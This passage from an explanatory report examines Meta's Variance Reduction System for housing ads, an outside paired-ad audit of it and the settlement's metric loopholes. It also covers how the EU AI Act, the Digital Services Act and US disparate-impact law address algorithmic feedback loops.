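Formally, the reviewer could request more information, and the court would settle disputes, but this right covered only information needed to check the agreed targets. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse received no data on costs and ran no advertisements of its own.

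### A test with paired advertisements

Imana and colleagues tested the system as ordinary customers. They ran each advertisement with and without the housing label that switches VRS on, for 24 hours and with a budget of $20 each time. Meta requires the label on real housing advertisements, so they used six others, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records and contained equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Using three audiences for each advertisement and testing separately for race and sex produced 36 pairs.

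Without VRS, the estimated variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, the variance was below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex needed less correction, because 15 of the 18 advertisements were within 5% without VRS.

The researchers could not see Meta's baseline. They estimated it from the average audience of all the advertisements with VRS switched on, which makes those advertisements look close to the baseline almost by definition. The raw shares are better evidence. These are the results for the hair product, which they expected Meta to show mostly to Black women:

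| Label on the advertisement | Share of showings to Black users |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

(The estimated baseline was 42%. It was below half partly because Meta matched fewer of the Black voters in the lists to accounts.)

The housing label therefore changed the audience a great deal. The employment and credit labels had much less effect, although Meta had voluntarily extended VRS to those advertisements. The settlement's targets did not apply to them.

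On average, advertisements with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. In four of the six tests with the hair product, both groups being compared saw less of the advertisement. Imana and colleagues call this levelling down, because the gap narrows without either group gaining.

The two versions of each advertisement went to different people so that they would not compete with each other, but rival advertisers could therefore have affected them differently. The label may also change something about delivery besides VRS. Repeating each test on three audiences reduces the first problem, but outsiders cannot address the second by switching on VRS alone.

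### Weaknesses in the terms

The settlement allowed these higher costs because none of its targets covers them. Imana and colleagues identify three ways to meet the targets without helping many people.

First, the targets are based on showings rather than the number of people reached. An advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has equal showings for men and women, so its variance is zero if the baseline is also equal. Measuring the number of different people reached would solve this.

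Coverage also gives every advertisement the same weight, whether it has a thousand showings or a million. Under the 81% target for race, a platform may leave 19% of advertisements uncorrected. Imana and colleagues estimated how many showings this could affect, using data on about 33,000 political advertisements with 1.3 billion showings in total. If the uncorrected 19% were chosen at random, they would account for 19% of showings, but if they were the advertisements with the most showings, they would account for 78.9%. The terms permitted either choice, but there is no evidence that Meta exploited this. Separate targets for small and large advertisements would close the loophole.

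The third weakness is that Meta could lower the variance by levelling down, which here means cutting showings instead of redistributing them. Suppose the baseline is half men and half women, and an advertisement is shown 600 times to men and 400 times to women. Showing it 500 times to each group would bring the variance to zero, but so would showing it 300 times to each. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025), by Upturn, an American non-profit that works on technology and justice, makes the same criticism. A rule that total showings must not fall would prevent levelling down.

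### Splitting the budget, and Meta's case

To find out whether the extra cost was unavoidable, Imana and colleagues tried a simpler method, dividing $20 equally among four campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They compared the results with those of a single $20 campaign under VRS. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the four campaigns reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person.

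Equal budgets do not guarantee equal showings, since some groups cost more to reach. Advertisers also could not use this method for real housing advertisements, because they do not know most people's race and the settlement barred them from targeting by it. Meta would have to split the budget for them, which would require assigning each person to a racial group before showing an advertisement, but the settlement allows race estimates only for measuring totals. VRS may cost more partly because it avoids sorting individuals by race, but nobody has measured how much of the extra cost this explains.

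Meta (2023) argues that removing discriminatory targeting options is not enough, because people's interests and activity can still affect which groups see an advertisement. It presents VRS as a way to address this by regularly measuring and adjusting the audience during the campaign. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) explains the system's technical design and describes it as part of several years of work on fairness. Before the targets took effect, the Justice Department concluded that VRS would substantially reduce the differences, and the reviewer's results support this. The privacy protections that limit what a reviewer can see also protect users from having their race recorded or exposed.

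Meta thus did what the settlement required, but the settlement's metrics did not cover the higher cost or smaller reach. A better test of the benefit to people looking for homes would be whether more members of the disadvantaged group saw the advertisements, enquired and moved in. Neither the settlement's metrics nor the paired tests covered enquiries or moves.

### After June 2026

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. The court docket reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* showed no request to shorten or extend it as of November 2025, and no later extension is known. If the agreement ended on schedule, Meta no longer has a duty under it to run VRS or report the results, and the government's promise not to sue over the same kind of conduct has also ended.

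The public record of results stopped much earlier. The Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*, lists five reviews, the last covering May to August 2024. The department's separate page for compliance news, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* (2025), is dated January 2025. With a review every four months, at least five more should have followed before oversight ended.

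It is unclear whether Meta still uses VRS. Meta's instructions for advertisers still required labels on housing, employment and financial advertisements in June 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded only trivial edits to Meta's help page on these labels in September. But Meta could keep the labels without VRS, because it also uses them to restrict targeting.

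Outsiders could repeat the paired test to check whether Meta had switched VRS off or weakened it. If the housing label no longer changed the racial make-up of an advertisement's audience, Meta had probably done so. The original 36 pairs cost at most $1,440 in advertising, and a researcher could repeat them every few months to see whether the gap was returning.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

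High-risk systems include those that target job advertisements, filter job applications, allocate work according to people's behaviour or traits, and assess whether people can repay loans. The list does not include music and video recommenders or systems that target housing advertisements. Its entries on policing concern individual people, so a program that forecasts crime by place appears to fall outside them. It is uncertain whether the Act covers a general advertising system that carries some job advertisements, because the list depends on a system's intended purpose.

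A bandit algorithm that updates after every application clearly continues to learn. It is less clear whether a model counts as continuing to learn if engineers retrain it offline and release a new version each month, though the feedback loop is the same. Article 10 partly fills this gap by requiring developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs.

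Other articles deal with what happens after release:

- Article 12 requires systems to log events automatically, and both developers and the organisations using the systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- Article 26 requires organisations that use a system to monitor it and inform the developer of risks.
- Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life.
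- Article 73 requires developers to report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

Together, these duties could reveal a growing gap. But the Act does not mention propensities, random slices or frozen models, and a developer might comply with logs that cannot separate the effect of a loop from other changes. Six months is also short, because a company that deleted its logs after that time and noticed a gap after a year could not go back to find out when the gap began.

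Public bodies and some private organisations, such as lenders that score borrowers, must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. They must update the assessment if circumstances change, but an assessment made before launch can only predict whether a feedback loop will form.

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must eventually comply. Routine retraining can change a system's behaviour without changing its design, so how regulators treat it will matter.

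### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act already applies to the recommenders and advertising systems of large platforms. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Google Search.

These companies must assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment must cover harm to fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, and consider how recommenders and advertising systems contribute. The companies must then reduce the risks they find, for example by testing and adapting their algorithms, and keep the supporting documents for at least three years.

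An independent firm audits compliance every year at the platform's expense. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and the same firm may not audit a platform for more than ten years in a row. These safeguards are stronger than the Meta settlement's, but the auditor checks against a vaguer standard, because the Act sets no measure such as variance and no limit on the gap between groups. A platform could describe discrimination as a risk each year without publishing a figure that can be compared with the previous year's.

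Outsiders have a better chance if they can get a platform's internal data. Under Article 40, regulators can demand data and explanations of how an algorithm works. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can also request internal data to study systemic risks. They could use several years of logs to check whether a gap grew after each retraining, and results from the platform's own experiments to compare users who received different versions of a recommender.

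But a platform can object that it does not have the data or that releasing them would expose trade secrets. Researchers cannot obtain propensities or a frozen model that the platform never saved. Platforms may also obstruct access. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which the Act treats separately from internal data.

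The Act also requires large platforms to publish a searchable archive of advertisements that includes the number of people each one reached. The archive can help researchers find skewed campaigns, but it does not show how the platform would have delivered the same advertisement without its algorithm.

### Disparate impact in the United States

No general US law requires companies to monitor feedback loops. The pressure to monitor them comes from discrimination law, mainly disparate impact, because a loop can widen a gap between groups without anyone intending it.

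In 2015, in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project*, the Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The plaintiff must point to a policy that causes a statistical gap, not just show that the gap exists. If the defendant then shows a legitimate reason for the policy, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that serves the same purpose. Evidence from a frozen model would help show that a policy causes the gap, and a test like the one with split budgets would help identify an alternative.

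The federal government has moved away from enforcing disparate-impact liability. Under an executive order of April 2025, agencies must give such enforcement the lowest possible priority. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workplace discrimination complaints, moved to close those based only on disparate impact. That December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. In January 2026 the housing department proposed to delete its disparate-impact regulation and leave the question to the courts.

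These steps do not repeal the laws Congress passed or overturn the Supreme Court's decision, so private lawsuits can continue. In May 2025, for example, a federal judge in California let plaintiffs pursue a claim on behalf of applicants nationwide that Workday's hiring software disadvantages those aged 40 and over. Disparate treatment also remains unlawful, and the government's case against Meta rested partly on it. However, disparate treatment is harder to prove when a gap grows through retraining without anyone choosing it.

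Some states are moving the other way. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on workers or applicants, whether or not the effect is intended. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact that cover automated decisions. California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, also apply discrimination law to automated decisions and require employers to keep the related data for four years. That is long enough to follow a system through many rounds of retraining, provided the data include the system's recommendations as well as the employer's hiring decisions.

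New York City has a more specific rule, which lets employers use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares groups by sex, race and combinations of the two, dividing each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. A drop in a group's ratio from 0.8 one year to 0.7 the next would be a warning, but the law doesn't require the auditor to compare years or explain a change. Employers with too little data may also use other employers' data or test data, so the audit could miss a feedback loop in their own system.

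State rules also face federal opposition. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Which duties could reveal a loop

None of these laws explicitly requires operators both to measure the same gap repeatedly and to compare it with the gap without the feedback loop, so monitoring depends heavily on what they choose to record.

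| Duty | What it produces | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: monitoring of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Performance data over the system's life | A loop, if the developer measures groups separately and keeps a comparison model |
| AI Act: assessment before first use | A description of likely harms | A snapshot |
| Digital Services Act: yearly assessment and audit | An account of risks and remedies | A trend, if the platform repeats the same measurements |
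| Digital Services Act: access for approved researchers | Internal logs and results of experiments | A loop, if the platform has saved suitable data |
| Meta settlement, due to end in June 2026 | Coverage figures every four months | A trend in the corrected gap, but not in the skew behind it |
| New York City: hiring audit | Selection rates by group | A snapshot each year |
| California: four years of employment records | Data on past automated decisions | A trend, if someone obtains and analyses the records |
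| US disparate-impact lawsuits | Evidence about a particular policy | Usually a snapshot, but possibly a loop if the court orders the release of logs and old models |
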